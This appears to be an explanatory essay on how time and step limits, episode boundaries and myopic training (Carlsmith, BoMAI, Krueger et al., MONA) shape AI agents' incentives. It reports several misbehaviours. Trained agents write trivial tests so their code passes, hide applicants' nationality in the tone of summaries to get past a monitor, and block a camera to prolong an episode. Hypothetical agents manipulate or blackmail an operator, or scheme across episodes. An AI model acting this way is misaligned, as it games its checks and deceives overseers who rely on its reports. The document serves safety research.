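An agent can end on time without having worked the whole time. After it appeared to have finished, the agent re-checked earlier work in 74 of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, and paused itself with a sleep command in 14.

A preliminary part of the study also compared a run's duration with its number of visible events. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex, so how well an event count stands in for time may depend on the harness.

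The study used one wording for its requests, and each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the study offers little evidence about agents that work for days.

### Limits from outside the agent

A language model has no clock of its own, so a limit in clock time has to come from outside it, either as an automatic cutoff or as a clock that the agent can read. A cutoff works regardless of what the agent believes about the time. For each task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko set a cutoff at twice the longest duration they requested and hid it from the agents. The cutoff was reached in 41 runs.

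A visible clock lets an agent pace its work and finish properly, but it confines the agent only if the agent acts on it. Fable 5.1 could check the time but still missed the requested duration in 96% of runs. Knowing the time can also help an agent plan around its limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. A designer who wants to confine an agent therefore needs the cutoff, whether or not the agent also sees a clock.

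A turn limit is easier to enforce because the harness already handles every message, so it can count them and stop the agent after 40. But 40 turns can take seven minutes or more than six hours. The agent can also do more in each turn, such as writing one long script instead of ten short commands. A token limit prevents that, but a ten-token command can still start a six-hour job or launch other agents with turns of their own.

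A limit on turns, like any limit on steps, caps duration only if each turn has a maximum length. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, each turn may contain at most 500 tokens, and the harness stops waiting for a tool after 60 seconds. A turn then takes at most 10 seconds of writing and 60 seconds of waiting, so 40 turns take at most 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. The timeout accounts for 2,400 of those seconds, and it is itself a limit in clock time. Unless the harness also shuts down the program it was waiting for, that program can keep running after the agent's last turn.

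## Does an episode boundary limit what the agent is trained to care about?

A turn limit fixes when an agent stops acting, but the agent may still be working towards something that happens after its last turn. Whether training encourages this depends on how the training algorithm uses the rewards. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on models that might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit that designers call an episode, usually because it looks natural and ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a user's conversation with a chatbot. The *incentivised episode* is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise.

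The incentivised episode includes only consequences that can influence updates to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July affects any update. It can also be much shorter. Designers often pick a unit after which the environment resets, and this intuitive episode then usually matches the incentivised one.

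The incentivised episode can differ from what the designers call an episode. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

Someone could make the same mistake with language models by treating the prediction of a single token as an episode and concluding that training never pushes the model to look further ahead. As Carlsmith understands it, training does push the model to do this, because what the network computes at one token also feeds into its predictions of later tokens, and training favours computation that helps with those too.

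### A test with a one-step horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a small test of whether a supposedly myopic agent ignores later rewards. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At every step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this action and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
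|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. But Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which in effect makes each step a separate episode, so an agent that maximizes only the current reward defects. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

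REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, passed. Its agents almost never learned to cooperate. The algorithm adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows, and with γ = 0 it uses only the reward from the same step. The benefit of cooperating arrives one step later, so it reinforces whatever the agent does then, which may well be defecting. On average, the update for cooperating therefore reflects only the immediate loss of 1/2 in reward.

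Q-learning did worse, although it too ran with γ = 0. The agent can't see its previous action, so it keeps one estimate of the reward for each of its two actions. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But it picks the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise, so it tends to repeat the same action many times in a row. Defecting then usually follows defecting and earns −1/2, while cooperating usually follows cooperating and earns 0. These two rewards dominate the estimates and make cooperating look better. An occasional defection in a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting again, so the two estimates stay close.

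In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In another set of five runs, which Carlsmith reprints, two agents did so. The algorithm's objective doesn't refer to the next step, but the agent learned to act as if it did because its current action was evidence of what it had done before.

Krueger and colleagues also tried *population-based training*, which trains several agents in parallel and at regular intervals overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0, and selection used only the reward from the last step of the interval. An agent that cooperates with probability p is about as likely to have cooperated on the step before, so its expected reward on any step is p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2, which rises with p. Selection therefore favours cooperators, and agents from large populations often failed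 the test, especially when the intervals were short.

Some failed even with an interval of one step, when selection covers no more time than the agent's own objective. Krueger and colleagues suspected that population-based training both optimises over a longer period and exploits the correlation between present and past actions. To separate these effects, they replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval. The agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. So a longer period is enough to produce cooperation, and the Q-learning result suggests that correlation is enough too.

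A remedy called *context swapping* moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although with ten agents and an interval of one step, cooperation still sometimes reached 20%.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a news recommender had to predict which articles users would click. Its choices also changed the users' interests and affected which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests drift faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the training increased drift only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, so only the stronger learners benefited from changing their users.

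The incentivised episode depends on everything that modifies or selects the agent, including processes outside the main algorithm. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft. The designers then keep the agent that does best in the final game. This selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, if that is possible. Developers who train several versions of a model and release the best one may create similar pressure, though Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker in some cases than the pressure from the main training algorithm. He recommends examining the training process in detail and running experiments, because the period that developers call an "episode" may not be the incentivised one.

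### A room that closes the episode

A comment on Carlsmith's text suggests finding the real boundary by tracing everything on a causal path from the agent's actions to its rewards. Such a boundary extends through space as well as time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed around this idea, called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), with all of those paths inside one locked room.

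Each episode has m steps. At each step, BoMAI prints a text on a screen, and a human operator in the same room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards in the current episode alone. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but before the door opens, the system completes the episode by giving BoMAI an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator comes in and starts it. The door then locks again.

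The operator may read and type slowly, but Cohen and colleagues add a separate time limit to make sure that an episode ends.

Suppose that at step 3 BoMAI persuades the operator to help it take control of a bank. The operator has to leave the room to do anything about this. By the time he makes his first phone call, every reward in the episode is already fixed, including the zeros for the steps he skipped, so control of the bank can't raise any of them. An agent that maximised its rewards over all future episodes would have a reason to seek control of the bank, because money and influence might bring it higher rewards later, but BoMAI doesn't count rewards from later episodes.

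This argument doesn't depend on the size of m. Even with a million steps per episode, outside power would be useless to BoMAI, because the rewards would be final before the door opened. But an agent with an internet connection could find outside power very useful even in a ten-step episode, since it could pay someone at step 1 to break into the reward system before step 10. A step count provides an objective that stops at the end of the episode, but the guarantee also needs a barrier that holds back the agent's outside effects until then.

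Cohen made a similar point about debate in his discussion thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). In AI safety via debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. A debate has a definite end, but Cohen argued that either debater would still gain by getting the judge to build another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and declares that debater the winner. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), proposes putting both debaters and the judge in the sealed room and having both debaters lose if the door opens early.

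The barrier has to stop information as well as people. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and an outer metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum layer, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build this.

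### What the theorem proves

BoMAI has to learn from experience how its rewards come about. It keeps a large set of *world-models*, programs that predict the next reply and reward, and plans each episode with the most probable one. Some of these models could be dangerously wrong. In one model, the reward is the number that the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone might change later. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI can't tell them apart from experience. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator, once outside, into starting a process that alters the stored number.

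Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the weights that the models have at the start. A model's initial weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use while an episode is under way and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. A model in which outside events influence the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, and that takes memory. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave this work until after the episode, when memory costs nothing. (The 2021 version also counts a program's internal states as memory.)

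The safety result, Theorem 5, concerns *benign* world-models. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1

The proof combines three claims. As BoMAI gains experience, its chosen model becomes arbitrarily accurate about what happens under BoMAI's own behaviour. If β is small enough, BoMAI very probably eventually stops using models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Under the *space requirements assumption*, any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The models that remain must therefore be benign.

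This guarantee concerns the long run, without establishing when the safe period begins, and for any particular β there is some chance that it never does. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the time before it. They also assume that the set of models includes a true one, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the room is sealed. The set is so large that no one could run the algorithm, and Cohen acknowledged in the thread that practical approximations might lose the guarantee.

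The evidence for the space requirements assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated tasks, Cohen and colleagues recorded the size of the smallest neural network that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally had larger networks, from 8 units for a task with 3 variables to 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables each. The measure is rough, since the networks for those last two tasks differ fourfold in size despite the equal number of variables. Cohen and colleagues claim only that researchers could test the assumption.

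### The operator's side of the door

Because unused steps earn 0, BoMAI has an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.8 per step and the operator is thinking of leaving with 80 steps left. If he left, it would lose 64 in expected reward, so it gains by saying whatever makes him stay.

Wei Dai, a commenter in the thread, raised a case of this kind. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would still say no, because an operator who hears yes will leave. Cohen replied that BoMAI can only do tasks that the operator can reward without leaving the room. Those tasks include "give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator" but not "give the true answer to a difficult question".

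This reply narrows the claim about what BoMAI is useful for but leaves the incentive in place. Neither paper addresses that incentive in its discussion of concerns. BoMAI's incentive to keep the door shut follows from a belief that the safety argument relies on. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that an open door means no more reward, and they argue that this belief alone is enough to make it unambitious about the outside world.

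A designer could instead reward the agent for the unused steps. At 0.8 per step, the agent in the example wouldn't care whether the operator left, and all its rewards would still be final before the door opened. But if the episode were going badly and the agent expected only 0.5 per step, it would gain by driving him out. To remove the incentive altogether, the reward for unused steps would have to equal, at every moment, what the agent expected to get by continuing.

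The number of steps matters inside the room. In the same exchange, a commenter put the chance above 90% that, with enough interactions and long enough answers, BoMAI's best way to get a high reward would be something like hypnosis. The commenter suggested limiting both the number of interactions and the length of answers. A smaller m gives the agent fewer chances to manipulate the operator, and the time limit caps how long it can keep him there.

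The papers discuss the possibility that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gives it high rewards. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he has left. This works only if he is still thinking for himself. If BoMAI has talked him into a harmful idea in pursuit of reward, he may spread it after the episode, and no rule about rewards prevents that.

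### When episodes can affect each other

Most training does not physically isolate the agent during an episode, so its actions in one episode may change the rewards in the next. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an alignment research forum, discusses whether a myopic agent, which cares only about the current episode, would still ignore such effects. In its example, a button gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more later. The post treats this as a simple model of deception, because an agent that hides its aims during training may also be giving up something now for a later gain.

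Even an agent that cares only about its own episode might refrain if it reasons about agents like itself. The agent in the previous episode faced the same button and reasoned in the same way, so it probably made the same choice. If the present agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which would make the present agent's total 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, which would make the total 0. Refraining therefore looks better, although it can't change what the predecessor did. This reasoning is called *superrationality*.

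The match between the agents doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that the predecessor pressed, given that the present agent presses, and b the same probability given that it refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining −10b, so a superrational agent refrains whenever

a − b > 0.1

A weak resemblance between successive agents is therefore enough for cooperation. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents came to cooperate through the same correlation, without any reasoning.

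An agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button gives the agent +1 now, but also subtracts 10 from its reward if it is past step 1,000. If the agent assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p, so it doesn't press if p is above 10%. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use might behave deceptively in training because it could already be in the situation where deception benefits it.

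In another of the post's cases, an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 and ends the environment, or one that takes 1 from it and gives the previous episode's agent 10. Although the agent knows that it exists, it may still benefit from pressing the second button, because it might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. If so, pressing that button makes its existence more likely.

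A commenter on the post replies that common training methods work against such cooperation. An agent that presses the button earns 1 more than if it had refrained, whatever its predecessor did. A policy-gradient algorithm that credits each action only with reward from the same episode will therefore reinforce pressing, even in an agent that started out superrational. The commenter expects selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, to be the exception, and still considers the agent's uncertainty about its own situation a notable concern.

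The REINFORCE result supports this reply, but the agent's policy in that test was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so the agent could not have reasoned about its predecessors. The reply also depends on training that includes similar situations and on the agent sometimes pressing the button. If a model first faces such a choice after training, training has not corrected how it responds.

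*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent never cooperates with its copies or considers which copy it is. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, partly fits this description. An agent that follows causal decision theory presses the button, because its predecessor's choice is already fixed. But in many such problems, agents that cooperate end up with more reward, so this agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that cooperates. A commenter also doubts that developers could give an AI such specific beliefs about its own origin, at least for now.

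The post suggests that BoMAI might escape some of these problems because it plans with only its most probable world-model and so ignores unlikely alternatives. The same commenter points out that this doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, since its most probable model then includes the simulation.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted model

BoMAI's objective is written into its planning procedure, so it can't develop a different one. A neural network has no such fixed objective. Training changes its parameters until it earns high reward, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore warns that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition.

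Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. As long as it still collects about as many in the first ten minutes, training doesn't select against this goal, because no update depends on what happens afterwards. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected for concern about consequences a trillion years from now, yet some people have that concern.

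The long-term goal might even earn more reward within the ten minutes. Carlsmith suggests that such a goal could be simpler for the network to represent, which would leave more capacity for finding coins. In that case, training would push the model towards a goal that extends beyond the episode, even though no reward or update does. A short incentivised episode therefore means that training doesn't respond directly to later consequences, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the trained model's goals can extend.

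*Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the related argument that several kinds of motivation could all lead to the behaviour that training favours most. Fitness-seekers want the thing that training selects for, or something close to it, such as reward. Schemers want influence to achieve some further aim. Other models may have a patchwork of motives that happens to produce the same behaviour. If they all behave alike in training, developers can't tell from the rewards which kind they have produced.

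A fitness-seeker that wants only the reward for its current episode has little use for power afterwards. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such systems often take little to satisfy, which makes them easy for others to manipulate. They might even respond to incentives from people who have no access to the AI project, such as a public promise to reward AI systems later for what they do today. If a model counts that promise as reward, its reward horizon extends past any episode boundary its developers set.

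A model can also be perfectly myopic and still do the wrong thing. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button, and that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The post considers such goals unlikely in practice, but their possibility means that watching what a model does can't establish that it is myopic in the intended way. A reply in the comments concludes that rewarding short-sighted behaviour is unlikely to be enough and that developers will have to inspect how the model reasons. They would first need a precise account of myopic reasoning, which, according to the post, nobody has yet.

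## What does optimising one step at a time prevent, and how large may a step be?

Developers have no precise account of myopic reasoning, but they can still choose which consequences an agent learns from. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent learns from each step separately, and an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA at Google DeepMind to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which needs at least two steps to work together, such as switching off a monitor at one step and cheating at the next. Developers don't have to notice the cheating for MONA to work, because the agent gets no credit at the first step for what it gains at the second, so training doesn't teach it to prepare for the cheating.

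### Approval instead of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the expected discounted return

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0, only R₁ is left, and the first steps of a long task often earn nothing by themselves. MONA therefore adds an *approval reward*, U, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent maximises

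R₁ + U₁

The overseer can look far ahead, but has to predict an action's consequences instead of observing them. Judging an action may take much longer than performing it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that during training an overseer could even commission a research project to evaluate a step.

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. An agent with a horizon of M steps maximises the expected value of

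R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(M−1)R_M + U

where U covers what comes after the M steps. M = 1 gives MONA, and an M as long as the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. (The formula in the paper adds up M + 1 rewards, but its experiments count M as here.) This is a hard cutoff.

The cutoff is less strict when M is greater than 1. If M is 2, the agent at step 1 takes account of the reward at step 2. But what it does at step 2 depends partly on the reward at step 3, so that reward can indirectly affect what it learns to do at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider the resulting behaviour hard to predict, though probably more benign than what ordinary training produces.

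The idea of training on approval is older than MONA. In a 2014 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which learn from an overseer's approval of their actions rather than from outcomes. David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, said in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that the essay already contained many of the relevant ideas.

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's effect in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could do better on its objective by controlling it directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a control incentive on X if a path of arrows leads from its action through X to a reward that counts in its objective.

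Under ordinary training, every later reward counts, and each action affects later rewards through the states in between. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts. By Theorem 3.1, the agent has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval, but on nothing later.

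Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step, for example by making a useless action look promising. MONA therefore doesn't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. The theorem also covers only the objective. A trained network may have other goals, just as a model trained on short episodes may not be short-sighted.

How well a MONA agent performs depends on the overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward that a human expert would collect after it. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over at the next step. The agent can always copy the expert, so it does at least as well as the expert from every state, and may do better. With a perfect expert, it finds the best possible policy.

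A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for hacks, but not always. Suppose an agent chooses between two three-step paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and earns 91 in total. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path. For the same reason, an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a long hack if the preparation happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, but the possibility prevented them from proving that a given horizon rules out hacks of a given length.

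### Two experiments with language models

In the first experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

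After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every test. Ordinary training had passed the reward for the program back to the first step, writing the tests, and so reinforced tests that were easy to pass. The MONA agent received the same two rewards, but each reinforced only its own step. It wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

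Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't also write trivial tests, since they are correct and should score as well as any others. Lindner answered that nothing in the training pushes the agent towards them, and that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher despite its instructions. The team didn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore shows that MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but the quality of the tests may be partly due to the scoring model.

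The second experiment was about hidden messages. The agent first summarised a loan application, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision was to grant every Welsh applicant the loan and refuse every English applicant, so nationality always predicted the right answer. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary.

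A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agents came close to this average. The agents with ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in their summaries. When the team switched only the nationality in the applications, the performance of the ordinarily trained agents dropped sharply, while the MONA agents performed about the same.

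The agents with ordinary training had conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

The monitor may not have caused this secrecy. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still used tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden messages than that agents learn to hide messages from a monitor.

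### Hiding the event that ends the episode

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid and can push two boxes. There is a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera points along the bottom row towards it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in only one box. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps.

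The agent can earn more by first pushing a box in front of the camera. It then pushes the other box into the hole, and the episode continues because the blocked camera doesn't detect this. The agent then pushes the blocking box into the hole too. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the intended solution's return is 0.92 and the hack's is 1.80.

The designers meant the episode to end when a box enters the hole, but it ends when a camera registers that event. The agent hides the event from the camera and so gains time to collect a second reward. The limit of 50 steps doesn't depend on the camera, so the agent cannot delay it this way. A limit defined by an event therefore needs a sensor that the agent cannot block.

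With MONA, the agent can block the camera as easily as before but has no reason to. The team calculated approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera brings that policy no closer to its goal, so it earns no extra approval, and the reward for a second box comes too late to count.

Farquhar and colleagues then increased the horizon M from 1 to 50. At M = 1, with accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended. As M grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack needed few steps. With a long enough horizon, it always blocked the camera.

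They also added random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent with a very short horizon often failed the task because it relied almost entirely on the faulty scores. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and in the interview Lindner said the range that still gave good behaviour was roughly 5 to 15 steps. Lindner thinks systematic errors could be a bigger problem than random ones, since an overseer who consistently overrates certain actions might reward the first step of a hack.

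MONA also works on agents that have found the hack, so it doesn't work only by keeping them from discovering it. The team applied MONA training to a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. The network learned the intended behaviour instead, about as fast as a new network had with MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the neural-network results and replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. The figures in the first two rows of the table come from data the original team released, so they confirm that team's analysis but are not an independent replication of the training.

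| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the approval was one classifier's estimate of how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of how likely it was to lead to hacking. The agent never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. These runs are therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacking, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

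### When approval depends on outcomes

The approval in these experiments never depended on what the agent achieved later. Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that did, using the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, and had it decide on the loan. They then used the reward from that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent still optimised a single step, but it soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model's decisions varied with the tone. The reward for the decision belongs to the second step, but the approval included it in the first step's reward. A horizon of one step therefore excludes later consequences only if the approval doesn't reflect them.

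Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The agent can make a single action look better than it is |
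| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator can return |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real environment | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

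They expect the second way to often be the right choice, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out.

The third way shows that a better forecast can make approval less safe. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

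Filan concluded more generally that the dangerous case is one where the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. Lindner agreed, but thinks the dangerous case is less common than the other two. Filan also gave the example of an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some goal, where the overseer can tell that it will probably reach the goal but not how. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves on this basis is again letting the outcome influence the approval, and said that the team has no general method for avoiding this.

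### Is the approval worth its cost?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. He pointed out that the overseer must do work that ordinary training leaves to the agent. For example, if an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the designer can wait until the reply arrives to give a high or low reward, and training then assigns the credit to the email. An overseer who must score the email before any reply has to predict how the recipient will react. Over a long task, the overseer may need to understand more than the agent does.

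When consequences take decades, training cannot wait for them, so someone has to make such predictions anyway. But Ngo's objection applies to the many tasks whose results appear within hours or days, where MONA gives up information that ordinary training would use.

Ngo also argued that short-sighted training does not in itself make an agent behave differently. Let U(s, a) now be the whole score that a myopic agent receives for action a in state s. The best return that a far-sighted agent can get from an action equals the reward for that action plus γ times the best return from the next state, s′. If U is to be that best return, the reward must be

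R = U(s, a) − γ · max U(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If an action scores 8, the best action in the next state scores 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 8 − 9 = −1. With these rewards, a far-sighted agent would ideally choose the same actions as the myopic one. So for every set of approval scores, some set of ordinary rewards produces the same behaviour, including any dangerous behaviour.

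This argument shows that a one-step horizon is not enough for safety. It doesn't show that MONA and ordinary training are equally safe in practice, because designers who train on outcomes reward things like passed tests rather than deriving rewards from an overseer's scores. Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence also fails if the agent can influence its own training signal, since a far-sighted agent then has a reason to seek states where the signal is too high. He considered it very unlikely that an agent would find a way to tamper with its training by chance. In the programming experiment, ordinary training led the agent to weaken its own tests within about 500 training steps. That is some evidence against his view, but writing the tests was part of the task, so the agent didn't need to gain unauthorised access to anything.

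Ngo's third argument concerns manipulation. Filan put it to Lindner with Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the AI plans to fill the book with propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who imagines the finished book may find the propaganda persuasive, or may see only that the book will sell, and so approve the first paragraph. The approval reinforces a plan that takes many steps, although each step earns its reward separately.

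Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it, because an agent that isn't already planning such a manipulation gets no reward for moving towards it. Filan answered with a case he admitted was unrealistic, in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly dazed and content. The overseer foresees being content and approves, which encourages the AI to make stronger versions. Lindner couldn't rule this out, but argued that a step that earns approval now will seldom also happen to set up a later hack.

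How much weight this deserves depends on how overseers form their judgements. Ngo argued that an overseer who predicts outcomes well enough to train a highly capable agent will also predict the manipulative parts well enough to be influenced by them. The frozen-model experiment partly supports him, because the hack returned when approval was based on an actual outcome. In Camera Dropbox, approval given without foreseeing the hack was good enough to teach the task, but that approval was calculated from a policy that already solved the task, which human overseers won't have.

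Farquhar and colleagues concede that, almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less of the measured reward than one with ordinary training. Their example comes from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought its move 37 in the second game was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

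Filan doubted that this move is a good example, because commentators seemed to understand it fairly well after seeing it. He thought some of the new openings that Go programs have discovered would be harder to approve, though looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, is often enough to see their point. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but had no such result to report. He expects MONA agents to become significantly better than people at some tasks, such as research, because he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

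In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the rewards. They made an exception for cases where the monitor might miss some failures and even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that remain are those the monitor cannot detect.

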